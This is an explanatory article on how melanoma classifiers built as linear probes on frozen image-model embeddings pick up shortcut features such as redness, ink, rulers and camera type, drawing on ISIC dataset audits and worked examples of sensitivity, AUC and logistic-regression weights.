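# Shortcut features in medical image classifiers built on foundation-model embeddings, with melanoma detection as the example

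## Melanoma images, embeddings and linear classifiers

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. The classifier used only the numbers that a large pretrained image model outputs for each photograph. When they made the test photographs redder, its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions.

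The lesions had not changed, so the classifier must have been treating a reddish picture as evidence against melanoma. A shortcut is a feature that a classifier uses because it correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, even though it is not a sign of the disease. Many shortcuts in medical images are artefacts, which come from how someone took or prepared the picture, such as ink on the skin, a ruler, a sticker, or a colour cast from the lamp or camera. An artefact is a shortcut only if it affects the classifier's output. Real features of the skin, such as sunburn around a mole, could also serve as shortcuts.

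### Melanoma and its signs

Melanoma starts in melanocytes, the skin cells that make the pigment melanin. In *Statistics at a Glance*, SEER, the US National Cancer Institute's cancer statistics programme, estimates 112,000 new cases and 8,510 deaths in the United States for 2026. Early detection matters because the outlook worsens steeply once the cancer spreads. Five-year relative survival, which leaves out deaths from other causes, is 100% while the tumour is confined to where it began, 76% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes, and 34% once it has reached distant parts of the body.

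An early melanoma can look like an ordinary mole, so doctors have to balance the risk of missing one against the risk of cutting out too many harmless moles (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*). If a surgeon has removed the lesion, a pathologist determines the diagnosis under a microscope. For lesions left in place, studies have to rely on follow-up or agreement among experts.

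The American Academy of Dermatology (AAD) teaches the public to check spots by eye using the ABCDE rule. In AAD's *What to look for*, A is for asymmetry, B for an irregular or poorly defined border, C for colour that varies across the spot (tan, brown or black, or areas of white, red or blue), D for a diameter usually above 6 millimetres, and E for evolving, which covers a spot that is changing or looks different from the rest. *Melanoma Skin Cancer*, a review, reports that the colour criterion flags 65% of melanomas and correctly rules out 59% of other lesions, the lowest specificity of the five criteria. Evolution flags 84% and correctly rules out 90%. A classifier given a single photograph has no record of change over time, so it lacks most of the information that makes E the best of the five.

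Specialists examine the skin more closely with a dermatoscope, a handheld lens with its own light that reduces reflection from the skin's surface. A dermoscopic image is a magnified photograph taken through this lens, showing colours and structures in the upper layers of the skin that the naked eye misses. Doctors read the image by identifying features such as a network of pigment lines, dots, globules, streaks, vessels, and white or blue-grey areas. One well-known sign of melanoma is the blue-white veil, which DermNet's *dermoscopy of melanoma* (2008) describes as an irregular, structureless area of blue pigment under a haze, as if the picture were out of focus. Some harmless blue moles and blood-vessel growths also have blue-white areas, but their colour is uniform, whereas in melanoma it is patchy and lopsided.

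It also depends on the instrument. Some dermatoscopes touch the skin through a layer of liquid, while others use polarised light and need no contact. Pham and colleagues note that the two modes bring out different structures. DermNet warns, particularly for pale melanomas, that pressing too hard can hide the blood vessels altogether. So the amount of red in a dermoscopic image can depend on how hard the user presses as well as on the lesion.

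Redness is hard to dismiss as a feature because some melanomas are not brown or black. Paolino, Pampena and colleagues (2024), in *Thin Amelanotic and Hypomelanotic Melanoma*, estimate that 2–8% of skin melanomas have pigment on less than a quarter of their surface, and found 153 such tumours among 2,800 melanomas in their own series. These tumours often look pink or red, usually with a little irregular pigment, often at the edge. Ebrahimi, Ostrowski and Fisher (2026), in *Unique Features of Melanoma Risk and Diagnosis in Red-Haired Populations*, link them to red hair and fair skin and argue that their low contrast may delay diagnosis.

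For early tumours of this kind, colour can even be among the better clues. In *More than one shade of pink*, three dermatologists assessed 133 dermoscopic images of lesions with little pigment, without knowing the diagnoses. The odds of melanoma were about 37 times as high when a lesion had more than one shade of pink. Only 27 of the images showed melanoma, so that estimate is imprecise, but only the direction of the association matters here. Pink inside a lesion can be a warning sign, and a classifier that treats redness as evidence that a lesion is benign risks missing the melanomas that doctors already find hardest to spot.

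### From photograph to embedding

Raw pixels are hard for a simple classifier to use, because two photographs of the same mole taken from slightly different positions differ in nearly every pixel. Developers therefore pass the image through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers called an embedding. Ideally, images with similar content get similar embeddings. The encoder often belongs to a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data so that others can reuse it for many tasks.

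CLIP, which researchers at OpenAI developed, set the pattern for the models that matter most here. It is a vision-language model with two encoders, one for images and one for text, and its training data are images with captions. Training proceeds in batches. For each batch, the encoders compute an embedding $x$ for every image and an embedding $t$ for every caption, and then the cosine similarity of every image with every caption:

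$$\text{similarity}(x,t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

The cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector moves closer to its own caption's vector and further from those of the other captions. In a batch of 100 pairs, training raises the 100 similarities between matching images and captions and lowers the other 9,900.

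No step in this procedure identifies which parts of a picture matter medically. Training encourages the model to encode anything visible that helps match a picture with its caption, and a caption in a medical article may well mention the body site or the type of photograph along with the disease.

Several groups have trained encoders of this sort on skin images. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2024), in the model card *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, describe a CLIP model trained on 105,550 dermatology images with text from the medical literature. DermLIP is another vision-language model for dermatology. PanDerm's developers pretrained it on more than two million images from 11 institutions, including dermoscopic images, clinical photographs and microscope slides. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, pooled 1.1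 million images from 29 public collections and used them to train a set of encoders called SkinMap, partly with captions generated from templates. Developers also use general encoders such as DINOv3, which was trained on everyday images without captions. Dreyer and colleagues took their embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP-type model for skin lesions.

### The linear probe

To get a melanoma classifier out of such an encoder, developers can freeze it, which means leaving its weights as they are, and train only a small linear classifier on the embeddings. This classifier is called a linear probe. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of an image $x$. The probe has one weight for each number in the embedding, collected in a vector $w$, plus a constant $b$, and it computes a score:

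$$s = w \cdot f(x) + b$$

In other words, it multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight, adds up the results and adds $b$. The logistic function then squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 gives $p = 0.5$, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. Developers interpret $p$ as the estimated probability of melanoma. The classifier outputs "melanoma" when $p$ is above a decision threshold, often 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but also causes more false alarms.

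Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for the training images that show melanoma and low for the rest. The usual method is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of models for retinal images, applies the same version of this method to every encoder it compares, and counts errors on the rarer class more heavily so that the probe cannot do well by favouring the common one.

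This design is appealing because it needs little computing power. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) used logistic-regression probes to compare four frozen encoders: MONET, DermLIP, DINOv3 and their own network, trained on skin cancer images. Using a free cloud account, they computed the embeddings in one session on a single GPU, and everything after that ran in minutes on CPUs. MONET's embedding has 1,024 numbers, so a two-class probe on it has 1,025 parameters to fit, compared with 428 million in MONET itself.

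A probe has few parameters to fit, so it can learn a lot from a small set of labelled images. Kunwor and colleagues sorted photographs of skin conditions into seven broad categories and trained a probe on MONET embeddings with ten labelled images per category. Its average accuracy across categories was 0.39, compared with 0.34 for a probe trained on the full training set. The extra labels did not improve accuracy in that test, though both figures are low (guessing would give 0.14).

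The same convenience encourages developers to use an encoder well outside its original subject. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies DermFoundation, Google's encoder for skin images, to photographs of the inside of the mouth without retraining it. However, ordinary probes read only the encoder's last layer and lose some accuracy. *DDxBasis* (2026), a method that reads all twelve layers of a frozen DINOv3 encoder, beat linear probes on all five of its medical image datasets.

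### Counting the errors

A single accuracy figure hides which of the two errors a classifier makes. PROVE-AI, a study that Pham and colleagues review, tested an open-source melanoma algorithm on 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas, at a threshold chosen in advance to catch about 95% of the melanomas. The reported percentages work out at these counts:

| | Output "melanoma" | Output "not melanoma" | Total |
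|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Other lesion | 318 | 190 | 508 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a classifier labels "melanoma", here 92 out of 95, or 96.8%. Specificity is the share of other lesions that it labels "not melanoma", here 190 out of 508, or 37.4%. Overall accuracy is 282 out of 603, about 47%. A program that always answered "not melanoma" would be 84% accurate on the same lesions while missing every melanoma, so sensitivity and specificity need to be reported separately. The figures at the start of this section show that the added red lowered the classifier's sensitivity and raised its specificity.

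Doctors also trade off missed melanomas against false alarms. In a meta-analysis of 100 studies that Pham and colleagues cite, experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3%. Primary care physicians had a sensitivity of 49.5% and a specificity of 91.3%, so they raised few false alarms but missed about half the melanomas.

Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold, so researchers often add a measure that doesn't. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the chance that a randomly picked melanoma has a higher score than a randomly picked other lesion, with ties counting half. PROVE-AI's 95 melanomas and 508 other lesions form 48,260 such pairs, and an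 AUC of 0.9 would mean that the melanoma scored higher in 90% of them. Random sorting gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but a fixed threshold will then miss more melanomas. A classifier with a good AUC can therefore have poor sensitivity in use.

### Encoded, correlated or used

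Three claims about redness need separate evidence: that it is present in the embedding, that it correlates with the diagnosis, and that the classifier relies on it. The first two are weaker than the third and easy to confuse with it.

Researchers can check whether an embedding contains a feature by training a probe to predict that feature, without needing a melanoma classifier. Gröger and colleagues trained linear probes on SkinMap embeddings that predicted patients' skin type, age, sex and geographic origin well enough to fill gaps in the records of their pooled collection. Any melanoma probe trained on such embeddings can use this information too, even if its developer never asked for it. Embeddings can also lack signs of disease. Kunwor and colleagues looked at each image's ten nearest neighbours in embedding space and found that their cancer-trained network hardly grouped images of the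 same unfamiliar skin condition together. This leaves a linear probe with little information for telling those conditions apart.

*Does the feature correlate with the label?* This can be answered for a collection of images without a model, by comparing how often the reddish pictures show melanoma with how often the others do. The answer can differ between collections. Among the 133 low-pigment lesions described above, several shades of pink were associated with melanoma. In a collection where most of the reddish pictures show harmless lesions, redness is associated with harmless lesions instead.

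*Does the classifier use the feature?* Suppose that reddening a photograph moves its embedding by a vector $d$. The score then changes by $w \cdot d$. If that product is zero, the added red has no effect on the output, even if the embedding plainly records it and redness closely tracks the diagnosis in the training data. If the product is negative, the added red lowers the melanoma score. In tests on general-purpose CLIP models, Dreyer and colleagues found signs that some strongly active parts of the representation contributed nothing to the output. Their red-tint experiment gives direct evidence about whether the classifier uses redness, because it changes the picture and measures what happens to the predictions. Redness in the embedding, or an imbalance in the training set, would only have been grounds for suspicion.

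## How artefacts become tied to diagnoses in skin image collections

Research on melanoma classifiers relies on a few public image collections, so an accidental link between an artefact and a diagnosis in one of them can affect many models. The best-known source is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which has run classification contests on its images since 2016. The archive has grown quickly. After removing duplicates, Gröger and colleagues had 1,696 images from the 2017 contest, 44,108 from 2020 and 401,059 from 2024 in their pooled collection. The 2024 images come from whole-body photography, mostly at US institutions, and are not dermoscopic.

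### The ISIC 2019 training set

The 2019 contest set is the most useful one here because it combines images from several hospitals and researchers have audited it repeatedly. ISIC (2019) supplied 25,331 dermoscopic training images, each with one of eight diagnoses. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* lists 12,875 images of ordinary moles, slightly over half the set, and 4,522 of melanoma. The rest are 3,323 images of basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads), 2,624 of benign keratosis, 867 of actinic keratosis (scaly patches caused by sun damage), 628 of squamous cell carcinoma, 253 of vascular lesions and 239 of dermatofibromas (harmless growths).

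ISIC credits the images to three collections. The Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, which treats difficult cases from across its region, provided 12,413. Another 10,015 make up HAM10000, which Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler assembled from a hospital department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia (*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, 2018). The remaining 2,900 or so images are in the "MSK" collection. *FLamby* (2022), a benchmark that splits the set by hospital and camera, assigns only 819 images to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and drops 2,084 others for lack of metadata.

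The collections also differ in the lesions they include. Tschandl and colleagues excluded lesions with no pigment and lesions under nails or on mucous membranes from HAM10000, so it lacks the palest of the pink melanomas described earlier. The Barcelona collection includes lesions on nails and mucous membranes, as well as lesions with little pigment.

Pathologists confirmed 53.3% of the HAM10000 diagnoses, including every malignant case, according to ISIC. For the others, Tschandl and colleagues accepted a mole as benign if it had not changed over three visits or 18 months, or if two experts independently gave the same benign diagnosis. They confirmed a few cases with confocal microscopy, which images living skin at nearly the scale of single cells.

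This means that benign and malignant lesions often took different paths through the clinic, and sometimes passed in front of different cameras. The four parts of HAM10000 show how far this can go:

| Part of HAM10000 | Images | Melanomas | Melanoma share | Confirmed by pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, MoleMax HD system | 3,954 | 24 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Vienna, mainly DermLite FOTO camera | 3,363 | 680 | 20.2% | 77.1% |
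| Vienna, scanned film slides | 439 | 67 | 15.3% | 100% |
| Queensland practice | 2,259 | 342 | 15.1% | 100% |

The Vienna department uses the MoleMax system to monitor patients who have many moles, most of which stay benign. Suppose a program could detect only whether a photograph came from MoleMax, and gave those photographs a low score and all others a high one. It would give the high score to 98% of the melanomas and 56% of the other lesions, which is an AUC of 0.71 for melanoma without any information about the lesion.

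### From clinic to label

Ink is the simplest case. Dermatologists routinely mark lesions with purple ink when they take a biopsy (Kim, Gadgil and colleagues, 2024). They biopsy the lesions that worry them, and those are more often malignant than the ones they leave alone. The doctor's suspicion therefore leads to the ink and also predicts the diagnosis. This links ink to malignancy when a collection combines biopsied lesions with moles that nobody removed. The link should be weaker in a collection like the Queensland one, where every lesion went to a pathologist. *Skin Deep Unlearning* cites a 2019 experiment in which a classifier had markedly lower specificity on 130 lesions with surgical markings than on the same lesions without them.

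Rulers get into images in much the same way. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, placing an adhesive ruler beside each one to record its size. A ruler can therefore be associated with malignancy even when the lesion beside it looks unremarkable.

Dermatologists use orange stickers to mark lesions. In the ISIC images, these stickers appear mostly on children, whose lesions are largely benign, so a classifier could learn to treat a sticker as evidence against cancer. It would then miss a melanoma in an adult whose dermatologist used the same stickers.

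Dark borders depend more on equipment. A dermatoscope's lens and contact plate block some light from reaching the edge of the sensor, which darkens the corners. The shape of the dark ring differs between devices, so Attia and Mukherjee describe it as a hidden label for the clinic. About a fifth of the Barcelona images have a dark frame. Tschandl and colleagues cropped their slide scans and MoleMax images by hand, which tends to remove such edges.

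An image's shape can also affect which artefacts reach the encoder. In *Distributed Learning for Melanoma Classification using Personal Health Train* (2021), the HAM10000 images measure 600 by 450 pixels and the Barcelona images 1,024 by 1,024. CLIP's standard preprocessing scales the shorter side to fit the encoder's input and keeps the central square. This removes a quarter of every HAM10000 image but none of a Barcelona image, so any dark corners in the Barcelona images remain intact.

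Hair in an image is a clue to where on the body the lesion is, and some diagnoses are more common in particular places, such as actinic keratoses on the face. Tschandl and colleagues kept images with hair in their collection because doctors see it in practice, but removed those where gel bubbles obscured the view. A bubble over the lesion is therefore a weak sign that an image came from another collection.

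Colour is harder to trace because the lamp, the polarisation, the camera and (for the older Vienna images) the film and scanner all affect it, as does later editing. For HAM10000, an expert dermatologist adjusted underexposed images and images with a visible yellow or green tint. This shifted their estimated lighting towards blue and red, but nobody made a matching correction to images that were too red.

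Some redness is in the skin itself. Tschandl and colleagues describe the Queensland patients as having severe sun damage, with dilated blood vessels often visible around the lesion. Melanoma and basal cell carcinoma together make up 28% of the Queensland images, compared with under 1% of the MoleMax images. Reddish surrounding skin could be associated with cancer for that reason alone, and camera calibration would not remove the association.

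### Auditing the ISIC images with MONET

Checking tens of thousands of images by hand for stickers and tints is slow. Kim and colleagues automated this check with MONET, the dermatology CLIP model introduced earlier. An auditor can type in a concept and compare how strongly two groups of images match it.

The method, which they call concept differential analysis, starts by scaling every image embedding to length 1 and averaging within each group. Write $m_+$ for the average over malignant images, $m_-$ for the average over benign ones and $t_c$ for the text embedding of a phrase such as "This is dermoscopy of red". The score for the concept $c$ is

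$$D_c = (m_+ - m_-) \cdot \frac{t_c}{\|t_c\|}$$

The score is the average cosine similarity of the malignant images to the phrase minus the average for the benign images. If the averages were 0.24 and 0.21, the score would be 0.03. A positive score means the concept is associated with malignancy in that collection.

In the first version of their paper, posted in 2023, Kim and colleagues compared 10,091 malignant with 61,151 benign ISIC images on 48 clinical concepts and eight artefacts. Ulcer, erosion, warty, pinkish colouring and blue colouring were most associated with malignancy. Orange sticker, hypopigmentation, salmon colour, dry skin and hyperpigmentation were most associated with benign lesions. The associations with ulcers and erosions make medical sense because skin cancers often break the surface, but the association with orange stickers has no medical basis.

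Oddly, pinkish is near the top of the malignant list, while salmon, which most people would call pink, is near the top of the benign one. MONET's imperfect recognition of concepts may be part of the reason. On ordinary clinical photographs labelled by dermatologists, it detected 21 concepts with an average AUC of 0.766, compared with 0.692 for the general CLIP model. There is less evidence for dermoscopic images. Two dermatologists looked at the images that scored highest for redness and agreed that they were red. Another possible reason is that pooling the whole archive mixes hospitals where the same colour has opposite associations.

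Kim and colleagues ran the analysis separately on the two largest groups, Barcelona (6,097 malignant and 6,205 benign images) and Vienna (1,824 malignant and 8,049 benign). Of all the concepts tested, "red" differed most between the two groups. Redness was associated with malignancy in the Barcelona images but with benign lesions in the Vienna images. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, the developers' summary of the journal version, repeats the general finding that concepts correlate differently with malignancy in different data sources.

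Kim and colleagues also ranked each group's images by redness. Among the reddest 500 and the reddest 1,000, most of the Vienna images were benign and most of the Barcelona images were malignant. These counts are weaker evidence than the differential score, because they depend on how many images of each class a group has. Only 18% of the Vienna images are malignant overall, against 50% in Barcelona, so a random thousand from Vienna would also be mostly benign. The differential score avoids this problem by averaging within each class.

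Vascular lesions are benign and often bright red, so they could have produced the Vienna pattern by themselves, but the group sizes suggest that neither the Vienna nor the Barcelona group included any. The "Vienna" group has 9,873 images, which is exactly the size of HAM10000 without its 142 vascular lesions. The Barcelona group is 111 images short of the full collection, which matches the number of vascular lesions in ISIC 2019 outside HAM10000. The size of the "Vienna" group also suggests that it includes the Queensland images, so it probably mixes images from two countries and at least four imaging set-ups.

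"Malignant" is also a broader category than melanoma. ISIC 2019 has 2,809 basal cell carcinomas outside HAM10000, which could make up as much as 46% of Barcelona's malignant images. HAM10000 has 514, or 28% of the Vienna group's malignant images. Many basal cell carcinomas are pink, so they push a classifier that separates malignant from benign towards associating redness with the positive class. They have the opposite effect on a classifier that separates melanoma from everything else, like the one Dreyer and colleagues trained, because they belong to its negative class. The Barcelona result is therefore compatible with redness lowering a melanoma classifier's score, even if that classifier was trained on the same images. Testing this would require a separate audit with melanoma as the label.

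### Training at one hospital, testing at another

If redness means opposite things at two hospitals, a classifier that learned from one should make predictable mistakes at the other. Kim and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks on each group and tested them on both:

| Trained on | AUC on images from the same group | AUC on images from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.885 | 0.707 |
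| Barcelona | 0.844 | 0.741 |

Both drops are large. To look for causes, they grouped the test images by appearance. They then used the differential score again to see which concepts distinguished each group with below-average accuracy from the most similar group with above-average accuracy.

Several of the groups on which the Vienna-trained network performed poorly stood out for concepts related to redness. In one, the network classified 55 of 74 malignant images as benign. The Barcelona-trained network's worst group stood out for pinkish, red and similar terms, and the network classified 103 of the group's 197 benign images as malignant. These errors match the audit's prediction that a network will miss red cancers if red lesions in its training data tend to be benign, and raise false alarms if they tend to be malignant.

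Still, redness is only a possible explanation, and only for part of the drop. The Vienna-trained network did worst on a group that stood out for blue, black, grey and flat-topped lesions, features unrelated to redness. The Barcelona images include nails, mucosa and difficult referrals that HAM10000 leaves out, and a network could fail on those however it handled colour. Some of the drop may also come from inflated scores on test images from the same collection as the training images. Nearly all the MoleMax images are benign, so a network that learned to recognise images from that system would score higher on Vienna test images and lose the advantage in Barcelona. Both collections also contain several photographs of many lesions, which would inflate those scores further if photographs of the same lesion appeared in both the training and test sets. Kim and colleagues didn't change the colour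 of the images and measure the effect, so we can't tell from their result how much of the 0.178 lost in one direction, or the 0.103 in the other, was due to redness.

### Classifiers trained with the lesion erased

Older, cruder work had already shown that skin images contain plenty of diagnostic information outside the lesion. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) covered up the lesions in two collections and trained networks on what was left. One collection had 2,594 images from the 2018 ISIC contest, and the other had 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching resource. Both contained only melanomas, ordinary moles and seborrheic keratoses, so this study tested melanoma against benign lesions, unlike the MONET audit.

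The researchers removed information from the images in stages. First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible. Then they covered it with a black rectangle, which hid the outline but still showed the lesion's approximate size. Finally they enlarged the rectangle to cover at least 250 by 250 pixels of each 299 by 299 image, or about 70%. They trained and tested a separate network at each stage, over ten random splits of the data.

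A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the test with the background neutralised as well. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image, so that every picture had the same surroundings. These are the AUCs from both rounds:

| Test | Full image | Lesion blacked out | Rectangle | Large rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
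| ISIC, original background | 0.863 | 0.773 | 0.771 | 0.711 |
| ISIC, averaged background | 0.815 | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.598 |
| ISIC to Atlas, original background | 0.835 | 0.723 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
| ISIC to Atlas, averaged background | 0.771 | 0.690 | 0.672 | 0.641 |

The network still scored 0.711 with the lesion and most of the picture hidden. It did just as well (0.715) when trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas, so what it had learned wasn't specific to one collection. As a check, Bissoto and colleagues also trained on blank images and got 0.50, the same as guessing.

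The 2019 paper emphasised a comparison with 157 German dermatologists, who had scored 0.67 on 100 ISIC images. That comparison is unreliable because the doctors judged different images, and their set contained only melanomas and ordinary moles. The important result is the gap between 0.711 and 0.50.

Part of that gap comes from the rectangle's size and position rather than from artefacts. The rectangle was larger when the lesion didn't fit inside the standard one, and off-centre when the lesion was. Lesion size is a legitimate clue to melanoma, although differences in magnification between photographs make it unreliable. The averaged-background test gives a rough idea of how much the rectangle revealed. In that test the surroundings were identical in every picture, so the large rectangle's size and position were nearly all that varied, and the network still scored 0.598. The rise from there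 to 0.711 must come mostly from the skin and artefacts around the lesion. Some of that could be real medical information, such as sun damage, though Bissoto and colleagues thought this unlikely because the standard diagnostic rules don't use it.

They also tried to add medical information by giving neural networks maps of where each lesion had structures that dermatologists look for, such as pigment networks and streaks. Adding a map to the full image did not improve the results, and neural networks trained on the maps alone did worse than those trained on pictures with the lesion blacked out.

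All this pointed to artefacts, so in the 2020 study Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven kinds by hand in all 3,466 images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches on the skin. None correlated more than modestly with melanoma. The networks might have combined several weak clues, or they might have used something nobody had thought to label. The researchers thought the second explanation more likely and suspected differences in equipment or procedure too subtle for people to notice. The MoleMax figures above show how informative such a difference can be, though they come from a different set of images.

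The artefacts were easy for a network to detect. Separate classifiers trained to spot them on full ISIC images had AUCs from 0.853 for gel bubbles to 0.982 for rulers and patches. With 90% of each image covered, the AUC was still 0.881 for rulers and 0.814 for ink. These networks, like the ones Kim and colleagues tested, learned their own features from the training images. The results show that the images contain information about artefacts that a classifier could use, but a frozen encoder might preserve more or less of it than these networks did.

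An audit can also report a shortcut that the classifier never learned, if the artefact is correlated with the diagnosis in the audit images. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed this in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a classifier on ISIC 2019 images, then audited it with copies into which they had pasted a microscope-lens artefact, mostly on melanomas. The classifier had never seen this artefact in training, so it could not have learned to associate it with melanoma. They then trained linear probes, a common way of auditing for shortcuts, to detect the artefact in the classifier's internal layers. As the artefact's correlation with melanoma in the audit images went from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance assigned to it rose to as much as 12% of the total. Their own method, which accounts for the diagnosis and the other artefacts at the same time, kept it below 1% in the last two layers.

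## How a linear classifier takes up a shortcut from a frozen embedding

A linear probe learns no features of its own, unlike the networks trained on the Vienna and Barcelona images. It can learn a shortcut only if the embedding encodes the artefact and logistic regression assigns weight to that information.

### What the encoder records

The encoder in the red-tint experiment was WhyLesion-CLIP. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, made it by further training OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, a general CLIP-type model, on 56,590 ISIC images. The general model had already been trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web. The ISIC images had no captions, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4V write a clinical report for each one. They then cut the reports down to short phrases, which gave them 438,000 image-phrase pairs,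 or nearly eight per image.

Colour is part of this vocabulary. The example phrases in the *Model Card for WhyLesionCLIP* are "dark brown", "bleeding" and "irregular shape", and an encoder can match a picture with "dark brown" only if its embedding records something about colour. The phrase presumably describes a lesion, though, so it is weak evidence that the captions also cover the colour of the surrounding skin. In at least one of the sample reports, GPT-4V did use something outside the lesion. It estimated the lesion's size from the ruler in the photograph, and training on phrases like that favours an encoder that records the ruler.

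An embedding can also encode an artefact that no caption names. Suppose the phrase "smooth border" appears mostly in captions of reddish photographs. Redness then helps match pictures with that phrase, so training will tend to preserve information about redness.

GPT-4V may have added links of its own, because it wrote its reports from the pictures and such models rely on context. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, whether it could see various objects in everyday photographs that contained them. For each object, they looked for the accompanying item that most affected recognition. GPT-4o-mini recognised the objects 88.0% of the time with that item in the picture and 67.6% without it. If GPT-4V likewise reported a sign of disease more readily in some surroundings, WhyLesion-CLIP could have learned the surroundings along with the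 sign.

Yang and colleagues' model converged quickly in training, and they suspected that its encoder might be matching images with phrases by telling patients apart, without learning much about disease.

The extra training also improved accuracy less than one might expect. Across five skin lesion datasets, linear probes averaged 82.8% accuracy with WhyLesion-CLIP and 81.2% with the original OpenCLIP model. Most of the information a probe uses to sort skin lesions was evidently already in the general embedding, which was learned from web captions that often mention colours and settings.

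### Lesion and background add up

A linear classifier applies the same weights to every image, so it can make good use of an artefact only if the artefact changes the embedding in much the same way whatever the lesion looks like. CLIP embeddings seem to come fairly close to meeting this condition.

The evidence is from everyday photographs. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, cut out objects and pasted them onto random backgrounds to make 300,000 composite pictures. For each one they computed three embeddings, all scaled to length 1: $v_a$ for the object alone, $v_b$ for the background alone and $v_{ab}$ for the composite. They then measured how closely the composite's embedding lined up with the sum of the other two:

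$$S = \frac{v_{ab} \cdot (v_a + v_b)}{\|v_{ab}\|\,\|v_a + v_b\|}$$

A score of 1 means the two point in the same direction. CLIP's ViT-L/14, which has the same architecture as WhyLesion-CLIP, averaged 0.81. SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model, averaged about 0.90. Encoders trained without captions, either on class labels or on images alone, averaged between 0.63 and 0.75.

A score of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, so the sum only roughly approximates the composite. The score may also overstate how additive CLIP's embeddings are. Zaazou and Thomas note that the embeddings of natural images occupy a narrow cone, and vectors that point in similar directions will get a fairly high $S$ whether or not they combine additively.

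Their second test is more convincing on this point. They pasted the same object onto more and more backgrounds and averaged the embeddings. The average moved closer to the text embedding of the object's name and further from those of background categories, as it should if the background is a separate term that averages out.

If the same holds for skin images, the probe's score splits into two parts:

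$$s \approx w \cdot v_{\text{lesion}} + w \cdot v_{\text{background}} + b$$

Reddish surroundings then change the score by about the same amount for a melanoma as for an ordinary mole, because a linear classifier cannot weight them differently in the two cases.

How far this applies to dermoscopic images is uncertain. The pasted objects had sharp outlines, whereas a lesion often fades into the skin around it. A red cast from the lamp also colours the lesion, so the cast isn't background in Zaazou and Thomas's sense.

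### How logistic regression sets the weights

Logistic regression has no information about which features are signs of disease, so it gives weight to any direction in the embedding that helps predict the label.

In a simple example, a training set has 1,000 pictures, half of them melanomas. (Dreyer and colleagues' training set was nearly as balanced, with 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions.) Each picture has two features, coded +1 or −1. The first, $z_1$, is +1 when the picture shows a real sign of melanoma, such as an irregular pigment network. It agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of the pictures. The second, $z_2$, is −1 for a reddish picture and +1 for any other. It agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of the pictures, because most of the reddish pictures in this collection show something other than melanoma. Within each diagnosis, the two features are independent.

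The lesion sign is present in 80% of melanomas and 20% of other lesions, so finding it multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4. In the same way, a picture that isn't reddish multiplies the odds by 9. Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds, which turns these multiplications into a sum:

$$s = z_1 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + z_2 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 1.39\,z_1 + 2.20\,z_2$$

These are the weights that logistic regression will find if there is no penalty on large ones, and the constant $b$ is zero because the classes are balanced. The 1,000 pictures fall into four groups:

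| Lesion sign | Colour | Score $s$ | Estimated probability of melanoma | Melanomas | Other lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Not reddish | 3.58 | 0.97 | 360 | 10 |
| Absent | Not reddish | 0.81 | 0.69 | 90 | 40 |
| Present | Reddish | −0.81 | 0.31 | 40 | 90 |
| Absent | Reddish | −3.58 | 0.03 | 10 | 360 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels every picture in the top two rows "melanoma" and every picture in the bottom two "not melanoma". The lesion sign changes the predicted probability but not the label. This rule is right for 900 of the 1,000 pictures, and no other rule based on these two features does better on this collection.

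At a hospital where the link with colour is reversed, so that redness agrees with the diagnosis in only 10% of pictures, the classifier's accuracy falls to 10%. A classifier that used only the lesion sign would score 80% at both hospitals, but training does not favour it because using redness gives 90% accuracy on the training data.

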